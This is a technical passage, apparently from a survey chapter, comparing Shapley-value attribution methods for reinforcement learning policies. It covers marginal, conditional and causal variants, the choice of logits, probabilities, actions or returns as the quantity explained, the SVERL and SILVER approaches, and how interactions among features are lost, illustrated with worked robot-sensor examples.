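Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values by distinguishing features of the outside world from the program's inputs. If we set the program's input for *a* to 1, its input for *b* stays the same, however the two sensors are related in the world. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, this is an intervention, written do(*a* = 1), which differs from observing that *a* is 1. When we set the inputs in *S* by hand, the others keep their original distribution, and the marginal function averages over that distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity.

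Their experiments support this less than they appear to. They used linear models and defined each feature's correct share as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Over 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone measurements, the marginal values came closer to this standard than the conditional values did. But for a linear model this standard is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments measure how far conditional values depart from marginal ones and cannot establish that the marginal ones are correct.

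The weakness of marginal values is that they depend on states that may be impossible. With *b* copying *a*, the robot never meets a state in which only one sensor is on. Suppose a network stops when both sensors are on and drives when both are off, as before. Let *p* be its probability of stopping when only *a* is on, and *q* when only *b* is on. The marginal shares are then

$$\phi_a=\tfrac14+\tfrac{p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac14-\tfrac{p-q}{4}.$$

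Any difference between the two shares comes from two states that the robot never visits. In a hand-written rule, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 show which sensor the rule uses, but in a trained network the two values may be arbitrary, because training never corrected the network's outputs in those states.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, therefore defend the conditional version. They created datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They trained models that identified the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not have the five largest shares. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when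 there was little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation had created additional outliers by combining readings from different points. This task is unusually hard on marginal values because its outliers are defined by implausible combinations of readings.

Their other main experiment used census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The penalty reduced the marginal importance of sex to zero but hardly changed its conditional importance. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as misleading, because the second network can reconstruct sex from the other features and treats people in nearly the same way as before. By Janzing and colleagues'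 standard, zero is correct if the network no longer uses that input. People can also manipulate marginal values by changing a model's outputs only on inputs that never occur in practice, because marginal values depend on those outputs.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", since conditional values have a problem of their own: they change when we add a redundant feature. Take two features, *A* and *B*, and add *C*, an exact copy of *B*. Once we know *B* or *C*, the other adds nothing. *A* comes before both of them in one third of the orders and after at least one of them in two thirds. Write Δ(*A* | *B*) for what *A* adds when *B* is already present. Then

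$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,\Delta(A\mid\emptyset)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(A\mid B),$$

$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\,\Delta(B\mid\emptyset)+\tfrac16\,\Delta(B\mid A).$$

Without *C*, all the weights would be one half.

Suppose a robot stops only if two independent sensors, *a* and *b*, are both on, and each is on half the time. When the robot stops, each sensor's share is 0.375. If we include an exact copy of *b* in the calculation, *a* rises to 0.417, while *b* and its copy get 0.167 each. Sensor *a* now appears two and a half times as important as *b*, although the policy has not changed. Together, *b* and its copy get less than *b*'s original 0.375. The marginal version gives zero to a copy that the policy doesn't read and leaves the other shares alone. Real policies often have redundant inputs, such as a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand.

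Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right for every purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit questions about a particular program, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit questions about the patterns the program learned from.

They tested the first kind of question on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their shares and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was expected because, in their linear model, a feature's marginal share is exactly the change in the model's score from setting that feature to its average.

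For the second kind, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from real measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only a few genes from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But when they switched to a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, marginal values did about equally well. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

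Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations of AI systems. This seems right for an engineer repairing a policy, but conditional values are useful to someone who wants to predict the policy from outside. A person seeing only sensor *b* would predict every stop of the first copied-sensor robot, and *b*'s share of 0.25 reflects that.

Conditional values are also harder to estimate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* explains that an exact calculation has to average over the states separately for every coalition. Software such as *shapr* (2025) offers many ways to approximate the conditional distributions, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) found that neither *shapr* nor a similar package provided confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores.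 The paper develops such intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Without an interval, an engineer may not know whether a small conditional share reflects a real correlation or estimation error.

Conditional values can also be undefined for the states that most need explaining. If *b* breaks and stays off while *a* is on, the robot is in a state it has never visited. If the calculation includes a third feature, the coalition of *a* and *b* has no value, because there are no past states with those two readings to average over.

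A cruder version of the marginal function draws each absent feature separately. This also breaks the links among the absent features, which can change the baseline. Suppose *b* copies *a* and the robot stops only if both are on. The robot stops half the time, but with separate draws both sensors are on only a quarter of the time, so the shares for a stop have to add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, analysts rated this version the clearest, but that doesn't show that it is faithful.

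### Adding causes

Neither the marginal nor the conditional version represents what causes what in the world outside the program. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do this by applying interventions to the world instead of to the program's inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(x\mid Z)\,\big|\,\mathrm{do}(Z_S=s_S)\bigr].$$

Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The season still matters because it affects the temperature. Marginal Shapley values assign zero to the season, and they give a 13-degree day the same explanation in autumn and winter, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

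They divide each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Let *T* be the coalition *S* after feature *i* has joined, and write $g_S$ for $\pi(x\mid s_S,Z_{\bar S})$, and likewise $g_T$. The contribution of *i* is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g_T\mid \mathrm{do}(s_S)]-\mathbb{E}[g_S\mid \mathrm{do}(s_S)]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g_T\mid \mathrm{do}(s_T)]-\mathbb{E}[g_T\mid \mathrm{do}(s_S)]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

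The direct part comes from giving the policy the observed reading of *i* while the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect part comes from how setting *i* changes that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) instead add features only in orders that place known causes before their effects, or only in the reverse orders to emphasise immediate causes. They fill in absent features with the conditional function. Restricting the orders gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three.

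They also tried the method on census data and placed age, sex, native country and race before all the other features. Sex had a fairly small share of the model's accuracy under ordinary conditional values, but it had the largest share under asymmetric values, about 3 percentage points, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

The copied sensors show how the methods differ. Suppose *a*'s reading causes *b*'s, and both are on. Each cell gives the share of *a* and then that of *b*:

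| Method | Policy reads only *a* | Policy reads only *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric (*a* first) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

If the policy reads only *b*, turning *a* on still stops the robot, because it turns *b* on. The causal method splits the credit between the two sensors, while the asymmetric method gives all of it to *a*, the original cause. If the policy reads only *a*, the causal method gives *b* no credit, because setting *b* has no effect on *a*.

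These results depend on *b* copying *a*. More often, two sensors agree because they detect the same wall. Setting one then leaves the other unchanged, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. We cannot tell these cases apart from the readings alone. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures that produce identical data, so the user has to supply the causal information. For asymmetric and causal values, *shapr* requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features. For causal values, the user must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

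Asymmetric values can be very sensitive to the causal order the user supplies. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input's share is 1/4. If the user places the first input before the second in the causal order, the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2, even though neither input affects the other. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

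### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two kinds of value on a policy for a real robot arm, which has to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy observes eight features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs a movement for each of the three joints and a command for the gripper. The policy always gives the same output in the same state, so the Shapley values divide the action itself rather than a probability.

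Remman and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. They then explained three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They used Kernel SHAP for the marginal values. For the causal values, they ordered the inputs with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

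The marginal values generally gave more credit to the two distances, and the causal values gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the distances accounted for over half of the total size of the marginal values for three of the four outputs. The difference makes sense because moving a joint moves the hand, which changes the distances, and only the causal values count this indirect effect.

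Remman and colleagues consider the causal explanations closer to human intuition, partly because a controller needs to know the positions of the joints it moves. But at the moment of grasping, the marginal values ranked the lever's current angle highest overall, while the causal values ranked it lowest. They call the causal result curious, since the lever's position should matter a great deal for grasping it, and suspect that the method moved some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the ordering.

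Remman and colleagues also acknowledge two flaws in that ordering. The target angle has no causal connection with the other features, but the software required a place for it. The software also made the joint angles causes of the gripper opening, which they may not be. The target angle received similar shares from both methods, which suggests that the first flaw did little harm. However, the study covers only three moments, and the researchers judged the explanations by how sensible they looked. They did not test the shares by changing a reading and observing how the policy responded. Their results show that a causal ordering can change an explanation considerably, but not that the changed explanation is more faithful.

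### Dividing credit among causal links

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the output among the arrows of a causal graph instead of among its features. If *a* influences *b* and the policy takes both as inputs, the graph has three arrows: from *a* to *b*, from *a* to the output, and from *b* to the output. An edge intervention fixes the value that passes along one arrow without changing what passes along the feature's other arrows. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, adds the arrows one at a time, in every order that places the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. It averages each arrow's contribution over these orders, then sums the averages for a feature's outgoing arrows to get that feature's share.

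This separates what *b* adds by itself from what it passes on from *a*. It also allows *a*'s direct arrow to the output to be added after *b*'s. The asymmetric method doesn't allow that order, so it never measures what *a* adds when *b* is already present.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, the first feature is a random number between 0 and 1. The second equals the first plus another random number between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two features. The observed values are 1 and 2. Ordinary causal Shapley values attribute 3/4 to the first feature and 5/4 to the second, while DAG-SHAP attributes 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues consider the ordinary causal Shapley values misleading because they credit the second feature for the part of its value that comes from the first.

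Sun and colleagues' own result overcorrects because it mixes two baselines. The calculation starts with both features at 0, but once the first arrow joins, it averages over the second feature's own random number, which adds 1/2. The first feature gets credit for this 1/2, which it did not cause. If we keep the random number at 0 until the second feature's arrow joins, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1. This matches how the 2 arose, with 1 inherited and 1 added. Ordinary causal values with the same baseline would be 1/2 and 3/2, so edge intervention still corrects the problem they identified.

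The method requires a complete causal graph without cycles. For the lever policy, the graph could connect the target angle only to the output and omit the doubtful arrows from the joints to the gripper. But an engineer would have to decide whether to include each possible arrow among the eight features. If any decision were wrong, the shares could be wrong too, and the error would not show up in their sum.

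## Which quantity is divided: a logit, a probability, an action or a return?

So far we have mostly divided the probability that a policy gives to an action. We could also divide the score, or logit, from which the network computes that probability, the action that the policy chooses, or the return that it goes on to earn. Efficiency holds for all four, so each set of shares adds up to its own total. But the totals differ, and the same feature can have a positive share in one set and a negative share in another.

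### Logits and probabilities

A policy network with discrete actions usually computes a logit $z_x(s)$ for each action *x* and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(x\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_x(s)}}{\sum_y e^{z_y(s)}}.$$

Suppose a policy has two actions whose logits are equal at the baseline, so each has a probability of 0.5. One feature then adds 1 to the first action's logit and 3 to the second's. Its share of the first logit is +1, which looks like support for the first action. But because the feature raises the second logit by more, the first action's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, and the feature's share of that probability is about −0.38.

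Raw logits have a more basic problem. Adding the same term *g*(*s*) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the term depends on the state. By additivity, however, it changes every feature's share of every logit:

$$\phi_i(z_x+g)=\phi_i(z_x)+\phi_i(g).$$

If *g* lowers both logits by 4 whenever the feature is present, the feature's shares of the two logits become −3 and −1 instead of 1 and 3, although the policy stays the same. With a suitable *g*, we could give the feature any share of the first logit.

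Attributions based on gradients have the same problem. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where a small alteration makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the network's final pooling layer but leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The problem does not require tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that different training runs may produce equivalent models with very different logits.

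The difference between two logits is safer, because the shared term cancels:

$$z_x(s)-z_y(s)=\log\frac{\pi(x\mid s)}{\pi(y\mid s)}.$$

In the example, the feature's share of this difference is −2, which has the right sign. With more than two actions, we can divide the log-odds of one action against all the others, which we can calculate from the probabilities alone. The SHAP package has a standard option for this. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses it because shares of a probability can be compressed near 0 and 1. The outputs of a deep Q-network (DQN) are instead estimates of return, so a term shared by all the actions reflects how good the state is. It affects the estimates but not the choice between actions.

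For the robot's stop, the log-odds shares are 2.82 for *a* and 1.57 for *b*. Sensor *a* gets 64% of the total, compared with 69% when we divide the probability. The two scales differ more near 0 and 1. Raising the probability of stopping from 0.99 to 0.999 is a change of only 0.009, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds and makes a failure to stop ten times rarer. The better scale depends on whether the engineer cares about the change in frequency or the change in odds.

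If we fill in absent features from data, we also have to decide whether to average the model's outputs before or after converting between log-odds and probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The average of the two probabilities is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the two procedures generally define different games, so engineers who report "log-odds attributions" should state which one they used.

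Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such disagreements even in a very simple model. It adds two independent, normally distributed features and a constant to get a score, converts the score to a probability, and answers "yes" if the probability is at least one half. Suppose the constant is 1, the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and both features are exactly at their averages. For a probit model, which converts the score with the normal distribution function, their formulas give these shares:

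| Quantity divided | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| Yes-or-no decision | 0.239 | 0.089 |

Learning that a feature is at its average does not change the expected score, but it removes uncertainty that, in this case, kept the average probability closer to one half. The two features therefore get credit for making the answer more certain, even though neither changed the expected score.

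### The chosen action

Many deployed policies always take the most probable action rather than sampling from their probabilities. Suppose the robot stops whenever its probability of stopping is at least 0.5. It stops if *a* is on and drives if *a* is off, whatever *b* reads, so the shares of the decision are 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, whereas the shares of the probability were 0.55 and 0.25. Sensor *b* raises the probability of stopping but never changes what the robot does.

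The decision shares depend on the threshold as well as the network. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot stops only if both sensors are on, so each gets half the credit. A small change in the network can have the same effect. With the threshold at 0.5, if the probability of stopping with only *a* on were 0.49 instead of 0.51, the decision shares would jump from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each, while the probability shares would each move by only 0.01. Kumar and Chandran show that decision shares also jump when the input crosses the threshold, so two almost identical states can have very different explanations.

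Choosing the most probable action, or argmax, also breaks the link between additivity and mixtures of policies. Suppose we average the robot's probabilities with those of a second network that always gives stopping a probability of 0.3:

| Sensors on | First network | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| only *a* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| only *b* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
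| both | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The decision shares are 1 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 0 for the second, which average to 0.5 and 0. But the averaged network stops only when both sensors are on, so its decision shares are 0.5 and 0.5. Sensor *b* gets half the credit even though it had none in either network. Shapley's additivity axiom still holds for sums of decisions, but the decision of an averaged policy is not the average of the separate policies' decisions.

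Beechey and colleagues reject numbering discrete actions and dividing the chosen action's number, because adding discrete actions has no meaning. Take the version of the robot that can stop, slow down or keep going, and that always chooses its most probable action. It keeps going with neither sensor on, stops with only *a* on, slows down with only *b* on, and stops with both on. If we number stop, slow down and keep going as 0, 1 and 2, the shares are −1.5 for *a* and −0.5 for *b*. If we swap the numbers for stopping and slowing down, the shares become 0 and −1. Both pairs add up to the full change in the action's number, but the second gives *a* no credit for a stop that only *a* can cause.

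With only two actions, the numbering causes little trouble because the average label is a rescaled probability. Numbers also make sense for continuous actions such as a motor's torque, where Beechey and colleagues propose dividing the policy's average action. But averaging over absent features can still produce an action the policy would never take. If a robot swerves left in half of the relevant states and right in the other half, its average action is to drive straight.

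### From predicted return to performance

Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that engineers can get the wrong answer when they use an agent's value function to find which inputs help it do well, even if the value function is perfectly accurate. Their framework is called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL).

The first example, Gridworld-A, is a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom row and has to reach the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the top adds 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The best move is always north. In a bottom square, the horizontal coordinate *x* has a share of 0 in the predicted return and the vertical coordinate *y* has a share of −0.5. An observer who knows neither coordinate expects a return of 8.5, and learning *y* lowers this to 8. But if *y* were hidden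 from the agent, it would still go north and its return would still be 8.

The same problem can make important inputs look irrelevant. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the value function is zero in every state. All nine squares get a share of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The value function gives the expected return for an agent that sees the whole board and plays well, so it does not measure what would happen if the agent could not see the threat.

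Dividing the probability of an action among features does not show how much each feature affects the return. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign should receive a large attribution for the decision to turn left, but it makes no difference to the length of the journey.

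To divide performance itself, they propose SVERL-P. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy that sees only the features in *S* and acts on the average of the original policy's probabilities over the visited states that match them. The local version uses this restricted policy in the state being explained and the original policy everywhere else:

$$v_{\text{local}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Bigr],\qquad
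\mu_S(x\mid s_t)=\begin{cases}\pi_S(x\mid s_t)&\text{if }s_t=s,\\ \pi(x\mid s_t)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the reward and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The global version hides the features in every state:

$$v_{\text{global}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Bigr].$$

Averaging the resulting shares over the states the policy visits gives one total for each feature.

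In Gridworld-A, local SVERL-P gives both coordinates zero. In the Tic-Tac-Toe state, it gives the largest shares to the opponent's two squares. Gridworld-B is more complicated because the best move is east from square 1 and north from every other square. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues published the expected returns for a five-square grid with the same best moves:

| Coordinates seen in this square | Return from square 1 | Return from square 2 |
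|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 6.83 |
| only *x* | 6 | 7 |
| only *y* | 4 | 6.5 |
| both | 6 | 7 |

From square 1, the shares are 4 for *x* and 2 for *y*. From square 2, they are 0.33 and −0.17. The share for *y* is negative because the two squares are in the same row. An agent in square 2 that sees only *y* cannot rule out square 1, so it goes east more often than an agent that sees nothing. An accurate reading can therefore hurt performance when the agent lacks the other reading. The global totals for Gridworld-B are 1.43 for *x* and 0.64 for *y*.

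In Gridworld-C, attributions for performance can differ from attributions for the probability of the best action. In one square, *x* has a larger share of that probability than *y*, but the two contribute equally to performance because *x* also raises the probability of the worst action. In another square, the coordinates have equal shares of the probability, but *y* contributes more to performance.

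Additivity explains the disagreement. Suppose the agent does not return to state *s*, and let *q*(*s*, *x*) be the expected return if it takes action *x* there and then follows its usual policy. The local value of a coalition is the average of these returns, weighted by the restricted policy's probabilities, so

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{local}})=\sum_x q(s,x)\,\phi_i(v_x),$$

where $v_x$ gives the probability of action *x*. A feature's share of the return therefore depends on its shares of all the actions and on what each action is worth.

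Suppose the three-action robot earns 10 for stopping or slowing down, both of which avoid a collision, and 0 for keeping going. Weighting the earlier probability shares by these returns gives 10 × (0.55 − 0.20) = 3.5 for *a* and 10 × (0.25 + 0.10) = 3.5 for *b*. Sensor *a* gets more than twice as much credit as *b* for the probability of stopping, but they get equal credit for the expected return because *a* makes slowing down less likely and *b* makes it more likely.

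Unlike the probability shares, SVERL-P measures each feature's contribution to the return. It takes more computation because the return has to be estimated for every coalition. It also requires a simulator, a model of the environment, or letting the agent act with some of its inputs hidden. Like any Shapley value, it shows how much a feature contributed but not how.

A Minesweeper example from 2023 illustrates the last point. On a board of 16 squares, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative performance shares. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They checked by dividing the probability of opening each unopened square, and the square's own share was positive. This supports their suspicion, but the second calculation hides features in the same way as the first, and they did not test the suspicion by intervening on the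 agent.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues separates explanations of behaviour, of outcomes such as the return, and of predictions of those outcomes. When an outcome is explained, absent features change how the agent acts, whereas when a prediction is explained, they change only the estimate, which may come from the agent or from an observer.

A vehicle that passes two junctions shows all three. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, although a left turn would lead to an equally short route. The sign at the second points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and a wrong turn there ends the journey. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10. Either part of a sign is enough to tell the vehicle which junction it has reached, so direction and distance always have equal shares:

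| Junction | Quantity | With no features | With both | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | actual return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second | predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, makes no difference to the return, and lowers the prediction. An engineer who saw only one of these rows could conclude that the sign helped, did nothing, or did harm, depending on the row.

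Shares of the predicted return sometimes match the policy's behaviour. In a dice game, the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither. After each choice, the game ends with probability one half and pays 1 if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps 5s and 6s and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show 3 and 6, their shares of the predicted return are −0.22 and 0.23, which nearly cancel. When both show 1, each has a share of −0.15. Across all 36 states, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

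Beechey and colleagues suggest that such shares might help an agent decide what to change, but whether they do depends on the game. At the first junction, both features have negative shares of the predicted return only because the vehicle is further from its destination, so it has nothing to correct.

The results are more mixed in the Taxi task, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the taxi is driving south to collect the passenger. The passenger's location has by far the largest share of this action, and the taxi's coordinates, *x* and *y*, have similar shares. For the return, *x* contributes more than *y*. For the predicted return, *y* and the passenger's location have negative shares, since the taxi is in a different row from the passenger and has not yet picked them up. Once the passenger is on board, the passenger's location and the destination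 contribute most to both the action and the return, and having a passenger in the taxi raises the predicted return.

The 2023 paper reported the performance shares of *x* and *y* the wrong way round. It also gave a plausible reason for *y*'s larger share, which was that once the taxi knows *x*, learning *y* stops it from trying to pick up the passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues corrected the figures and explained that this argument covered only some of the coalitions. The episode supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility, because experts found a convincing explanation for a share that belonged to the other feature.

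The three targets also behave differently when we summarise many states. If we use the conditional characteristic function with the states that the policy visits, each feature's average share of an action's probability is zero. This is because the conditional probabilities for any coalition average to the policy's overall probability of the action, so the marginal contributions average to zero. The same holds for predictions. Averaging signed shares over an agent's experience therefore makes every feature appear not to matter. Averaging absolute shares avoids this but loses the direction of the effect. Shares of the actual return need not cancel, which is why the totals for Gridworld-B could be 1.43 and 0.64.

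### What one step leaves out

All these calculations start from a single state and divide the result among that state's features, so anything that influenced the decision in another way gets no share.

For example, suppose the robot's network remembers recent readings. Sensor *b* came on a moment ago, both sensors are now off, and the network gives stopping a probability of 0.9 whatever the sensors now read. If we leave the memory in place for every coalition, the probability stays the same, so both sensors get zero. These shares correctly add up to a difference of zero, but they do not explain the stop. We could treat the memory as another player, and it would then get the credit. To trace that credit to *b*'s earlier reading, we would have to make the past readings players and run the network again over the whole sequence.

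Later actions raise a similar problem. A robot may turn left because the left turn leads to a charger two junctions away. Dividing the left turn among features credits only what the robot observes now, even if its network has computed a route. Dividing the return accounts for later rewards, but local SVERL-P keeps the original policy in all other states, so observations at the later junctions get no share. Global SVERL-P hides features at every step but combines their effects into one number per feature, so it doesn't show which later decision depended on a feature.

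The attributions also leave out earlier actions. The vehicle reaches the second junction because it turned right at the first, but the shares at the second junction go only to its sign. A record of past actions can receive credit if the state contains one. In the version of Mastermind that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the agent sees its previous guesses and their clues. When it guesses the right code, the previous guess and its clues have large shares of the action, the return and the prediction. These shares show that the information was useful, but not why the agent made the previous guess.

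### Building a simpler policy from Shapley values

Shapley shares for single states do not describe a policy as a whole, so some researchers have tried to turn them into a simpler policy that people can read. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) propose one such method, later known as SILVER, in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. They tested it with three training algorithms on two classic control tasks and reported that the simpler policies performed as well as the originals.

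Qian and Zhao (2026) describe the original procedure in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. It calculates the Shapley values of many states and treats each state's values as a point in space. It then groups the points into one cluster for each action and looks for boundary points midway between the cluster centres. It maps these boundary points back to states and fits a linear equation to them, which serves as the readable policy.

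Some of these steps are hard to justify. Different states can have the same shares, for example if they differ only in a feature that the policy ignores, so the shares do not always identify a state. The midpoint between two cluster centres may also not be a real boundary. If the shares divide the probability of one of two actions, efficiency implies that the policy switches where the shares add up to 0.5 − *v*(∅), and the midpoint need not meet this condition.

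Qian and Zhao also object that SILVER assumes states with similar shares lead to the same action. They accept this for two actions but argue that it fails for more, because a state can lie near several clusters at once. Their version uses the original policy to determine the action for each boundary state. For the game MsPacman, which has nine actions, it must fit the simpler policy to 36 boundary points, one for each pair of actions.

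*ReShap* drops the boundary points. It runs the original policy for 1,000 episodes, records every state and action, and fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the full record. It also calculates Shapley values for the recorded states but doesn't use them in the fitting, so replacing them with random numbers would produce the same simpler policy. How well that policy imitates the original is therefore no evidence that the Shapley values are faithful.

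The results also show how little a single measure of success can reveal. Fidelity here means the percentage of states in which the simpler policy chooses the same action as the original. On LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land gently, *ReShap* reports these figures for a policy trained with the DQN algorithm:

| Simpler policy | Same action as the original | Return, relative to the original |
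|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agrees with the original more often but earns less than half as much. Fidelity counts every state equally, although a few wrong actions near the ground can matter more than hundreds higher up. A simpler policy's mistakes can also lead it into states that the original rarely visited. *ReShap* therefore treats return as its main measure. That makes sense for someone who wants a readable policy to use, but not for someone who wants to understand the original, because a copy that earns twice as much as the original is behaving differently.

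The linear regressions predict an action's number and round it to the nearest valid one, so they failed for the reason Beechey and colleagues gave against averaging action labels. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the regressions' return fell to almost nothing. High fidelity can also be uninformative. The policies trained with the A2C algorithm for both Atari games each took the same action in every recorded state, so a rule that ignored the screen would have matched them perfectly.

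As the copied sensors showed, even perfect agreement in a varied task would leave open which inputs the original policy uses.

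## What happens to inputs that matter only in combination?

Even after we settle what "absent" means and which quantity to divide, the shares can leave out something an engineer needs to know. For example, three robots might have the same two obstacle sensors but different policies. The baseline again has both sensors off, and we divide the probability of stopping.

| Sensors on | AND robot | OR robot | Additive robot |
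|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| only *a* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| only *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The additive robot's probability is 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*, where a sensor counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

With both sensors on, all three robots stop with probability 0.9, and every sensor has a Shapley value of 0.4. Suppose sensor *a* fails and turns off. The AND robot's probability of stopping falls to 0.1, the additive robot's falls to 0.5, and the OR robot's stays at 0.9. An engineer deciding whether *a* needs a backup would see the same 0.4 in each case.

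The shares are equal because each one averages two marginal contributions. In the AND robot, *a* adds nothing if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second. In the OR robot, it adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. In the additive robot, it adds 0.4 either way. The average is 0.4 in all three cases, so it doesn't show how *a*'s contribution depends on the order.

A different averaging rule would not distinguish the three robots. The two sensors are interchangeable in each robot, so symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to 0.8. Any method that satisfies both axioms must assign 0.4 to each sensor. This is a reasonable way to divide credit between interchangeable sensors, but giving only one number per sensor loses the difference between the robots.

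### Products

Kumar and colleagues support their criticism of Shapley values for non-additive models with a model that multiplies its features together. The features are independent and each has an average of zero. If even one of them is absent, the average output is zero, so only the full coalition has a value other than zero. With *d* features, each therefore receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\,x_1x_2\cdots x_d,$$

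whatever its own size. With readings of 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature gets one third, although the largest reading is fifty times the smallest. Marginal and conditional values agree here, because the features are independent.

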